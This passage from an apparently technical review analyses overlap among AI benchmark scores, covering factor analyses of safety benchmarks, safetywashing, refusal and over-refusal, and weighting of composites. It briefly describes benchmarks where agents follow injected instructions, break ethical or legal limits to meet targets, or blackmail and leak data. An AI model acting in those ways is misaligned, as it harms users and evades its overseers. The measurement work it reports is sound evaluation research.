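A simpler check is to recompute the correlation with one developer left out at a time. This moved the near-zero correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm to values between −0.22 and +0.39. Another check, from *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), is to compute the correlation separately within each model family, since differences between families could produce the whole correlation. This requires several models per family, which safety panels often lack.

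If several transcripts come from one attacker or one conversation, they need to be resampled as a group when estimating uncertainty. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in groups of six, and each group shares the same background material. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons made the uncertainty intervals for four models' ability 11–27% wider.

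### Overlap that pairs do not reveal

A list of the highest correlations can miss overlap that involves several signals jointly, as with the score that was the average of a probe and a judge. The problem gets worse with more signals. If nine signals are uncorrelated and a tenth is their sum, the tenth correlates at only 0.33 with each of them, which is below any reasonable cut-off. The overlap does show up in the eigenvalues. One of them is exactly zero, which means that some weighted sum of the ten signals never varies.

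*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) gives a less extreme example, using the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial reasoning and robotics. Only two pairs of benchmarks had rank correlations above 0.8. Each benchmark's scores were then predicted from the other eleven, with every prediction tested on a model left out of the fit. The other benchmarks explained 71% of the variance in ERQA, which tests reasoning from a robot's point of view, and 60% of the variance in MindCube, which tests whether a model can piece together a scene from several views. Neither ERQA nor MindCube was in the two highly correlated pairs. RealWorldQA alone, which has a correlation of 0.76 with ERQA, would explain only about 57% of ERQA's variance.

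Testing on models left out of the fit matters a great deal when the panel is small. In a separate analysis, Navasardyan and Davtyan fitted ERQA to ten of the other benchmarks by ordinary least squares, using the 27 models with all the necessary scores. That fit explained 95% of the variance, which corresponds to a VIF of about 18, while the 71% corresponds to a VIF of 3.4. The analyses also differ in method and in the models they include, but overfitting probably explains much of the gap, because even ten unrelated signals would explain about 38% (10/26) of the variance in a fit to 27 models.

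If some models are missing scores and each correlation uses only the models that have both scores, the correlation matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which are impossible with complete data. The evaluator then has to drop the models with missing scores or fill those scores in.

### Effective dimensionality

The participation ratio summarises all the eigenvalues in one number, and it is the usual measure of effective dimensionality:

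effective dimensionality = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

If *k* signals are uncorrelated, all the eigenvalues equal 1 and the ratio is k²/k = k. If the signals are perfect copies, one eigenvalue equals *k*, the rest are zero, and the ratio is 1. Two signals with correlation *r* have eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r, so the ratio is 4/(2 + 2r²) = 2/(1 + r²). The probe and the judge have a correlation of 0.95, so their effective dimensionality is 1.05. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1.6.

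The participation ratio can miss a redundant signal. The squared eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, so for *k* signals the ratio equals k/(1 + (k − 1)m), where *m* is the average squared correlation between pairs. It therefore depends only on the number of signals and this average. For the ten signals above, it is 8.3, even though one of them is entirely redundant. The VIF and the condition number detect such a signal because they respond to the smallest eigenvalues, while the participation ratio mostly reflects the largest.

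*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied the participation ratio to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models on six benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, the effective dimensionality was 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 academic subjects), had a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, changed it by 0.30, the largest change for any benchmark.

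Chance correlations in a small sample can lower this value even when the signals are independent. Sha and Zhao estimate that *T* independent signals measured on *N* models would give about TN/(T + N). For six signals and 4,576 models this is 5.99, so chance cannot explain the observed 1.7. With 18 models, though, six independent signals would give about 4.5, so a measured value of 4.5 would not be evidence of overlap.

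### Testing the dimensions against chance

The psychologist John Horn proposed a more detailed comparison in 1965, called parallel analysis. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes a common version. The analyst shuffles each signal separately, randomly reassigning the existing scores on each benchmark among the models. This leaves the spread of each signal unchanged but destroys the correlations between them. After many rounds of shuffling, the analyst compares the largest eigenvalue of the real data with the largest from each shuffle. If it exceeds, say, 95% of them, the analyst counts the first dimension as real and tests the second eigenvalue, continuing until one fails.

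An older rule keeps every eigenvalue above 1. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix average 1, so at least one almost always passes, even when the signals are unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives an example with six benchmarks of general ability and nine models. The first eigenvalue, 3.73, was above the chance threshold of 2.91. The second, 1.49, would have passed the older rule, but it was below 1.92, the level that shuffled data exceeded in 5% of rounds. The analysis therefore found one dimension.

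Wang and colleagues found no common factor among three safety scores and two knowledge tests on 18 models. With rank correlations, the first dimension held 40.8% of the variance. For five signals, that is an eigenvalue of 2.04, which is below the threshold of about 2.18. Ordinary correlations gave 48.7%, or 2.44, which is above it. The choice between two standard kinds of correlation can thus decide whether a panel this small appears to have a common factor. Finding no common factor also doesn't prove that the signals are independent, because with 18 models, moderate overlap can easily fail the test.

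Parallel analysis can also miss smaller factors when another factor is very large, a problem Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling a signal keeps all its variance, including the part due to the dominant factor, and that part raises the noise level that smaller factors must exceed to be detected.

This can be severe with correlation matrices, because the eigenvalues must add up to the number of benchmarks. In another of Krakauer's panels, with five benchmarks and 19 models, the first eigenvalue was 4.50, which left 0.50 for the other four together. The threshold for the second was 1.48, so no second dimension could have passed, whatever the benchmarks measured. The same applies to the 23 cybersecurity tasks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), where the first dimension held 95% of the variance across ten models and parallel analysis kept only that one. A larger study,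 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), reports a single factor with 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models, and this factor may also be masking smaller ones.

This matters for safety scores if a weaker dimension is the one people care about. If a set of benchmarks mostly measures how readily models refuse, parallel analysis might miss a weaker but real second dimension. Dobriban and Owen propose subtracting the estimated first factor and testing what is left. In their simulations this found more of the hidden factors, but the number it found also varied more, and they believe it kept too many on a set of human genetic data. In the simulations of *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), shadowing occurred only when one factor was more than four times as strong as the other. *Nonparametric Identification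 of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that the newer versions of parallel analysis still have this problem.

### Split-half checks

A split-half check of a benchmark's items shows how noisy a single score is. The evaluator divides the items at random into two halves, scores every model on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Each half has fewer items than the full benchmark and is therefore noisier, so the usual correction turns a correlation of *r* between halves into 2r/(1 + r) for the full length.

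Noise can hide overlap. If two benchmarks measure exactly the same thing but each has a split-half reliability of 0.70, their scores will correlate at only about 0.70 and appear partly distinct. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that when the other benchmarks in their study predict one poorly, it may measure something new or may just be noisy. Wang and colleagues were able to test for noise. For AgentHarm, the correlation between halves was 0.93, or 0.96 after correction, and R-Judge specificity reached 0.99. Noise that small could hardly hide a strong correlation between the two. Their measure of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios was less consistent, with a corrected value of 0.70.

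Splitting the models into groups shows whether a dimension is stable. Sha and Zhao applied this method to BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, treating each task as a signal that is 1 if a model passes and 0 if it fails. Over 153 models, the raw effective dimensionality was 29, the second highest of the 22 benchmarks and variants they examined. Another version of BigCodeBench had the highest, at 33.

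Most of those 29 dimensions failed further checks. Only about eight were larger than in shuffled data, and the eighth was only 1.03 times the threshold. Sha and Zhao also split the 153 models randomly into halves 50 times and compared the dimensions found in each half. The average correlation between halves was 0.86 for the first dimension, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 from the third onward. They conclude that two or three dimensions replicate reliably, which seems generous given these figures, although three were enough to reproduce the ranking of the models almost perfectly.

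The raw number was so high partly because the data are pass/fail. Each task adds some noise, and over a thousand tasks this noise produces a long tail of small eigenvalues that raise the participation ratio. In Sha and Zhao's simulations with pass/fail data, the ratio was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of dimensions, and parallel analysis came closer. They describe the ratio as an upper bound for this reason, but it can also be too low. For a benchmark of function calling (a model's use of software tools), the ratio was 1.5, while one of their parallel analyses kept three dimensions.

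### Overlap depends on the models and transcripts

All these numbers depend on the population in which the signals are measured, and changing the population can reverse even the sign of a correlation. Sha and Zhao selected 188 models because detailed scores were available for them, and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation was about +0.5. The interval for the smaller group, −0.71 to −0.54, is narrow and far from +0.5. Such an interval accounts for chance differences between samples from one population, but not for the selection of the 188 models, which overrepresented well-known ones.

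Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to differences in model size, but their own figures make it doubtful that size is the whole explanation. After adjusting for size, the correlation is still negative (−0.625) in the 188 models and positive (+0.32) in the 3,502 models of known size on the full leaderboard. Something else about the smaller group, such as how its models were trained, presumably contributes.

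Other overlaps are much more stable. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro was between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao examined, while the effective dimensionality of the six benchmarks ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. An evaluator could therefore drop either BBH or MMLU-Pro with some confidence, but would be unwise to rely on a trade-off between MATH and MuSR.

Scores often overlap less among strong models than across a mixed population. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality of 1.78 for all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard, but 3.94 for the top 10%. One reason is that a wide range of ability makes scores on every benchmark rise and fall together. Suppose each of two scores is the sum of a general ability and an independent part with a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 4 across all models, the scores correlate at 4/5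 = 0.80, and their effective dimensionality is 1.22. If ability has a variance of 0.5 among models of similar strength, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the effective dimensionality rises to 1.80.

Selecting the top models by average score exaggerates the effect. It removes much of the variation in that average, which is close to the first dimension, so the remaining dimensions look larger. Overlap also doesn't fall steadily as models improve. In groups of 500 models ordered by average score, Sha and Zhao found an effective dimensionality of 2.65 among the weakest, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. It is safest to measure overlap on the kind of models that the combined score will compare, although this often means fewer models and wider intervals.

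The mix of transcripts has a similar effect on the correlation between monitors' scores. Suppose two monitors make unrelated errors, and each scores harmful transcripts on average three standard deviations higher than harmless ones. In a test set that is half harmful, their scores will correlate at 0.69 because both monitors separate the two groups. In traffic where one transcript in a thousand is harmful, the correlation will be about 0.01. To check whether the monitors make the same mistakes, an evaluator should compute the correlation separately for harmful and harmless transcripts. In this example, it would be zero within each group, in both the test set and the traffic.

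## What factor analyses of safety benchmarks have found

Factor analysis explains why scores move together, which counting their dimensions does not do. It assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, produce the correlations. For example, if several benchmarks all reflect how readily a model refuses requests, one factor should account for most of the correlation among them, and an evaluator could merge those benchmarks before choosing weights.

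### The factor model

With one factor, the equation for each benchmark is

score = loading × factor + specific part

Each AI model has its own value of the factor. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly its scores are linked to the factor, and the specific part is the variation it shares with no other benchmark, including noise. If the scores and the factor are standardized, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. Analysts estimate the loadings by finding the values that best reproduce the observed correlations.

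A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, chosen to have as much variance as possible. It includes variance specific to each benchmark, so it appears to explain more than a factor does. If three benchmarks all correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 67% of the variance, but a single factor explains only 50%. If the three are uncorrelated, the first component still accounts for 33%, while a factor explains nothing.

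With two or more factors, many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations. Suppose benchmarks A and B each have loadings of 0.6 on both of two factors, while C and D have loadings of 0.6 on the first and −0.6 on the second. A and B then correlate at 0.72, as do C and D, but neither A nor B correlates with C or D. Loadings of about 0.85 and 0 for A and B, and of 0 and about 0.85 for C and D, give the same correlations. The first description has a general ability plus a trade-off, and the second has two unrelated abilities. The names of the factors are therefore interpretations, even when the number of factors is clear. Analysts call the choice between such descriptions rotation, and they usually prefer the one in which each benchmark has a high loading on only one factor. A common method, oblimin, also lets the factors correlate.

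Two indices show how well the loadings reproduce the correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the mismatch relative to the degrees of freedom. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the mismatch with that of a model in which all the benchmarks are uncorrelated. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 counts as a close fit, and a CFI above 0.95 counts as acceptable.

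### From capability factors to "safetywashing"

The earliest factor analysis of language models dealt with capabilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three moderately correlated factors explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as one might expect with only two more models than tasks. A Bayesian analysis, which handles small samples better, produced much the same groups of tasks.

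TruthfulQA and BBQ, which people often count as safety tests, had the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ tests for social bias. Burnell and colleagues suggest that both require a model to reason about the answer instead of relying on stored associations.

Later studies did not settle on three factors for capabilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor, with loadings above 0.76 on all ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found an acceptable fit with two factors on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad factors such as language understanding and reasoning into several narrower skills. The number of factors evidently depends on which tests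 and models the analyst includes, so a count from one set of benchmarks does not carry over to another.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the overlap between safety tests and capability a subject of its own in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting capability gains as safety progress. They standardized the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. They then oriented all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, and computed the rank correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score.

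| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It does not fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| TAP | It resists automated jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | It does not echo the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
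| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as strongly correlated with capability as a typical capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. They add that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

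Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as a poor tool for safetywashing because more capable models score worse on it. When metrics are combined, however, a negative correlation with capability creates as much overlap as a positive one of the same size. Capability accounts for about 77% of the variance in the WMDP ranking and 68% in the ETHICS ranking, so WMDP is more redundant than ETHICS in a sum that already includes a capability score. Ren and colleagues also call correlations below 0.40 low, but with only 26 models, that classification is uncertain near the cutoff. An observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.68.

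*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) supports the main finding with newer data. It found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlate more strongly with capability tests than with one another. It also tested the earlier result on BBQ. The average absolute correlation of BBQ accuracy was 0.15 higher with reasoning tests than with other bias tests (interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the question cannot be answered, and a model can get this wrong through prejudice or careless reasoning.

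A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can also depend on the metric. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge scores with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for 20 models. The correlation was 0.76 for R-Judge's official F1 metric but only 0.16 for specificity, although both are computed from the same answers. For specificity, the correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models they tested. Researchers who claim that a benchmark really measures capability therefore need to specify the metric and the models.

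### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied factor analysis to safety benchmarks themselves. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with item response theory, a method from educational testing that models the chance of passing each item:

log-odds of passing = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

For example, if an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 has log-odds of 2 of passing it, or an 88% chance. Items that separate models sharply count for more in the ability estimate than they would in a plain pass rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used priors to stabilize these fits, estimated eight abilities for each of 134 models, and ran the factor analysis on the correlations among the eight abilities.

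A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, but the CFI of 0.88 was below the conventional threshold. Three factors explained 77% and raised the CFI to 0.97. The table shows how the benchmarks grouped and how each one scores a model's answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | What scores the answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
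| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
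| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health requests | String matching | Contextual harm |

The refusal factor has the best support. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The refusal factor is almost unrelated to the truthfulness factor (0.01) but correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm.

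The other two factors are less reliable because each depends mainly on one pair of benchmarks. AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58, and TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer at 0.52. The factor names are also questionable, since Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests but loads on the truthfulness factor.

Each group of benchmarks also has its own scoring method. Language models score all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, string matching scores both on the contextual-harm factor, and smaller specialised models score the remaining two. The content of the refusal benchmarks is enough to explain their pattern, since a model that refuses more often would gain on three of them and lose on OR-Bench-Hard. AdvBench and Health-ORSC could plausibly group together because both scores are sensitive to how models word their refusals, rather than because both test the same kind of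 harm. Scoring the same answers with several methods would distinguish between these two explanations.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are unsure whether there are two factors or three. One version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two, and the RMSEA did not indicate a close fit for any number of factors they tried. Eight benchmarks give only 28 correlations, and a three-factor fit leaves 7 degrees of freedom, which allows only a weak test of the model.

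They also fitted the factors directly to the answers on single items, without estimating benchmark abilities first. On models left out of the fit, adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood (a measure of how well a fit predicts the answers) by 14,718. A third improved it by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. They treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion and use three to describe the rest. Every criterion they report rejects a single safety factor.

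### What happens when one score is reversed

In the same data, the average correlation depends heavily on the direction in which each benchmark is scored. The three correlations among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard average −0.18, because one is strongly positive and two are strongly negative. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores makes the two negative correlations positive and raises the average to 0.78.

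Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then tested how well 25 adaptively chosen items could reproduce the ranking of models on the full composite. The rank correlation was 0.79 with the original directions and 0.96 after the reversal. For a composite of all eight benchmarks, the reversal raised the correlation with 25 randomly chosen items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of their methods for choosing items produced.

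The variance of the composite explains much of this. The average of the three standardized abilities has a variance of 0.21 with the original directions and 0.85 after the reversal. With the original directions, the strongest shared signal mostly cancels out, so the errors from using only 25 items are larger relative to the differences among models.

However, a high score on OR-Bench-Hard originally meant that a model answered harmless requests, so reversing the score gives models credit for refusing them. The new composite measures refusal strictness very well, but it would be a poor measure of safety, because a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The reversed composite is easier to recover from a few items, but that is a reason to prefer it only if the evaluator wants to measure strictness. An evaluator who values both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless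 ones should keep two separate scores, or accept that their average will be harder to estimate from a few items.

### Benchmarks that share a label

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks for the same safety concept repeat one another, as the near-duplicates in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data might suggest. Their set was much wider, with 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and 53 models from 31 families. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a common label, such as refusal, bias or privacy, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the better models all scored nearly the same and four because the rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format.

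Capability tests with the same label ranked the models similarly, but safety tests often did not. Many correlations among benchmarks of refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content) were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution against concluding that the benchmarks are flawed, because a concept like bias may have several dimensions.

They also predicted held-out answers to single items for each pair of benchmarks, once giving each model one shared ability and once giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared the two methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.012 for capability tests with the same label. The gain was 0.032 for safety tests with the same label and 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal (refusing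 harmless requests).

The last figure looks like evidence for two separate traits, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found opposite ends of one factor. The two results may be compatible, because the shared-ability fit cannot represent an inverse relationship. If the over-refusal scores kept their original direction, the fit would have failed even for a single trait that affected the scores in opposite directions.

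The way a benchmark collects and marks answers also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues took the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal and predicted the correlation between each pair from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free text that must match a key, and free text that a language model judges. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they grouped the formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

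These numbers are limited evidence about safety benchmarks, because only one of the three concepts is about safety. Concept and format also partly vary together. The free-text refusal tests use language-model judges, while free-text reasoning tests such as GSM8K and MATH compare answers with a key. Reasoning and comprehension tests also rank models similarly, so under the two-way coding, a reasoning test paired with a comprehension test often counts as "same format, different concept" with a high correlation. That would raise the format coefficient and lower the concept coefficient even if the judge had no effect of its own.

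Other comparisons hold the concept fixed and still show an effect of format. The multiple-choice version of SGBench tests refusal, but its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of free-text refusal tests. Bias benchmarks also grouped by design. A model's rank on BBQ's gender questions predicted its rank on BBQ's race questions better than it predicted its rank on another benchmark's gender questions.

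Together with the refusal factor, this suggests that safety benchmarks are most likely to be near-duplicates when they share both a concept and a format, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.57 within a group of five harm benchmarks that use a mix of scoring methods. An evaluator who relied on labels to decide which scores to merge would therefore combine some that measure different things and count some behaviours twice because they appear under different labels.

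### Agent benchmarks and exchanged scorers

Benchmarks for AI agents overlap even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads (prompt injection). ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target.

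They summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if the models' average ranks are all equal. W was 0.10, and four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so there was no sign of agreement. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate on ODCV-Bench, 12%, but the injected instructions in AgentDojo succeeded against it almost every time.

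The calculation of W covers only the 11 models with complete results, and ten of those had a failure rate of zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranked them. The study therefore could not test the most interesting pair, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which are the only two of the four benchmarks that target the same risk. The exact value of W also depends on how ties are handled. Recalculating it from the published rates with the standard correction for ties gives about 0.19, which still shows no agreement. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation between some of the benchmarks.

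AgentDojo tests models in several simulated workspaces, including banking and travel. Li and colleagues found that the four workspaces with enough data ranked the models similarly, so random noise probably doesn't explain the disagreement, at least for AgentDojo. The same disagreement appears among Wang and colleagues' 18 models, where Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89, and the worst R-Judge specificity, 0.04. AgentHarm did agree with their jailbreak test, which also measures compliance with harmful requests.

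*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how well models' average safety scores would generalize to other benchmarks and scaffolds (the software that runs a model as an agent). The generalizability coefficient ranges from 0, if the ranking of models reflects only the choice of tests, to 1, if other tests would give the same ranking. With four benchmarks and four scaffolds, it was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variation came from different models doing well on different benchmarks. Tripling the number of benchmarks and doubling the number of scaffolds would raise the estimated coefficient only to 0.51. Gringras concludes that the data do not support using a single safety index in deployment decisions, although the interval is too wide to rule out a reliable index.

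These studies compare whole benchmarks, so they cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scoring. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separates the two for five benchmarks that derive their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. For each benchmark's prompts, the study used all five scoring methods on the same answers. Across 13 open models, the median standard deviation in the share of answers marked unsafe was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, since the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models.

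The scorers differed in strictness. The one from ForbiddenQuestions marked 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, while the one from JailbreakBench, which requires specific harmful details, marked about 12% of answers to the same prompts. Standardizing the scores before combining them removes a uniform difference in strictness, but changes in the order of the models are harder to remove. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks as the prompts and scorers changed.

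Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared rankings within single categories of harm. For fraud, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.81 between fraud and other categories within one benchmark. For privacy, the average correlation was only 0.29 between benchmarks, but 0.69 with other categories within one benchmark. A model's privacy score thus depended more on which benchmark produced it than on the topic. Political campaigning and a category for hate, harassment and violence showed the same pattern as privacy. The scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as a refusal followed by an explanation, or a general account of how people misuse surveillance cameras.

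### Shared causes and separate parts

Whether a low correlation between tests is a problem depends on how the tests relate to what they measure. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* describes two possible relationships, which differ in the direction of causation. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the scores. For example, if models differ in their general tendency to refuse, those that refuse more will score higher on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The two tests are then roughly interchangeable, their correlation should be high, and the factor model is suitable.

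In a formative measure (*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, 2025), the parts jointly make up the construct. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies. Doctors and midwives rate heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and add up the ratings. The five ratings don't need to share an underlying cause. A baby can have a normal heart rate and poor muscle tone, and the total is useful because it covers both.

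Low correlations among such parts are not a problem, since each part adds information the others lack. Factor analysis can mislead here because a part with a low loading looks like a poor item, but removing it would change what the total means. If someone removed breathing from the Apgar score because it correlated weakly with the other signs, the remaining four might fit a single factor better, but the score would miss babies who cannot breathe.

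The safety of an agent looks more like the Apgar score than like refusal strictness. Resisting injected instructions, declining harmful tasks and respecting legal limits are different behaviours, and an operator may need all of them. On this view, the low W that Li and colleagues found shows that none of their benchmarks can stand in for the others, but it is not evidence against any of them. The generalizability coefficient also matters less, because it treats the benchmarks as a random sample from a larger pool. An evaluator who deliberately chose four risks does not expect the ranking to stay the same with four different ones.

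But a low correlation can still be a problem in a formative measure. The five signs in the Apgar score need not correlate, yet two midwives who assess the same baby should arrive at similar totals. Likewise, two benchmarks that are each meant to measure privacy as a whole should rank models similarly. A correlation of 0.29 means that at least one is a poor measure of the whole, or that they cover different parts of it under the same name. A low correlation can also come from noise, which is a problem in formative and reflective measures alike.

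An evaluator cannot tell from the correlations alone which kind of measure they have, because that depends on what causes the scores and what the total is for. One combined score can contain both kinds. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are correlated strongly enough that their average can serve as one measure of refusing harmful requests. Willingness to answer harmless requests should then be a separate part of the combined score, even though it is negatively correlated with refusing harmful ones, because a useful model needs both.

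## Fixing the weights in advance

When there is no target, or too few cases to fit weights on, evaluators usually standardize the signals and average them with equal weights. Psychologists have defended equal weights for decades, mainly by arguing that the choice of weights makes little difference. This is often true of the overall ranking, but much less true of which model ranks first.

### The case for equal weights

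In *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938), the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that with many positively correlated signals, almost any two weightings give nearly the same score. If ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.5 and someone draws each weight at random between 0 and 1, the weighted score will typically correlate at about 0.98 with the plain average. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the figure would be about 0.87. What the benchmarks share adds up under any positive weights, while their separate parts partly cancel out.

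Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, applied the idea to prediction. Suppose the signals and the target are standardized, the signals are uncorrelated, and each of the best weights is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing one of these weights with 0.5 raises the mean squared prediction error by the square of the difference, which averages 1/48. With two signals, equal weights explain about 4 percentage points less of the target's variance on average. Wainer's own figure was half as large, and Connolly (1979), in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*, reports the correction. Wainer concluded that prediction very rarely calls for unequal weights, even when the best weights are known exactly.

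Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, replied that these assumptions can hold for three signals at most. When signals are uncorrelated, their squared weights add up to the share of the target's variance that they explain. If the weights average 0.5, their squares average at least 0.25, so four signals would explain all of the variance. Rozeboom accepts that equal weights usually do well if the signals are similar and the best weights are not too uneven. But even when most weightings agree closely with the plain average, some can disagree sharply with it.

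*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared equal weights with fitted weights on real data. In a study that predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, the predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.60 using equal weights and 0.57 using fitted weights, the latter on cases left out of the fit. In a study that predicted faculty ratings of 111 students from three measures, the correlations were 0.48 with equal weights and 0.38 with fitted weights. But fitted weights did better, at 0.46 to 0.34, in a study that used 11 test scores to distinguish psychosis from neurosis in 861 patients. Dawes estimates that fitted weights begin to outperform equal weights at 15 to 20 cases per measure, and the psychiatric study had 78.

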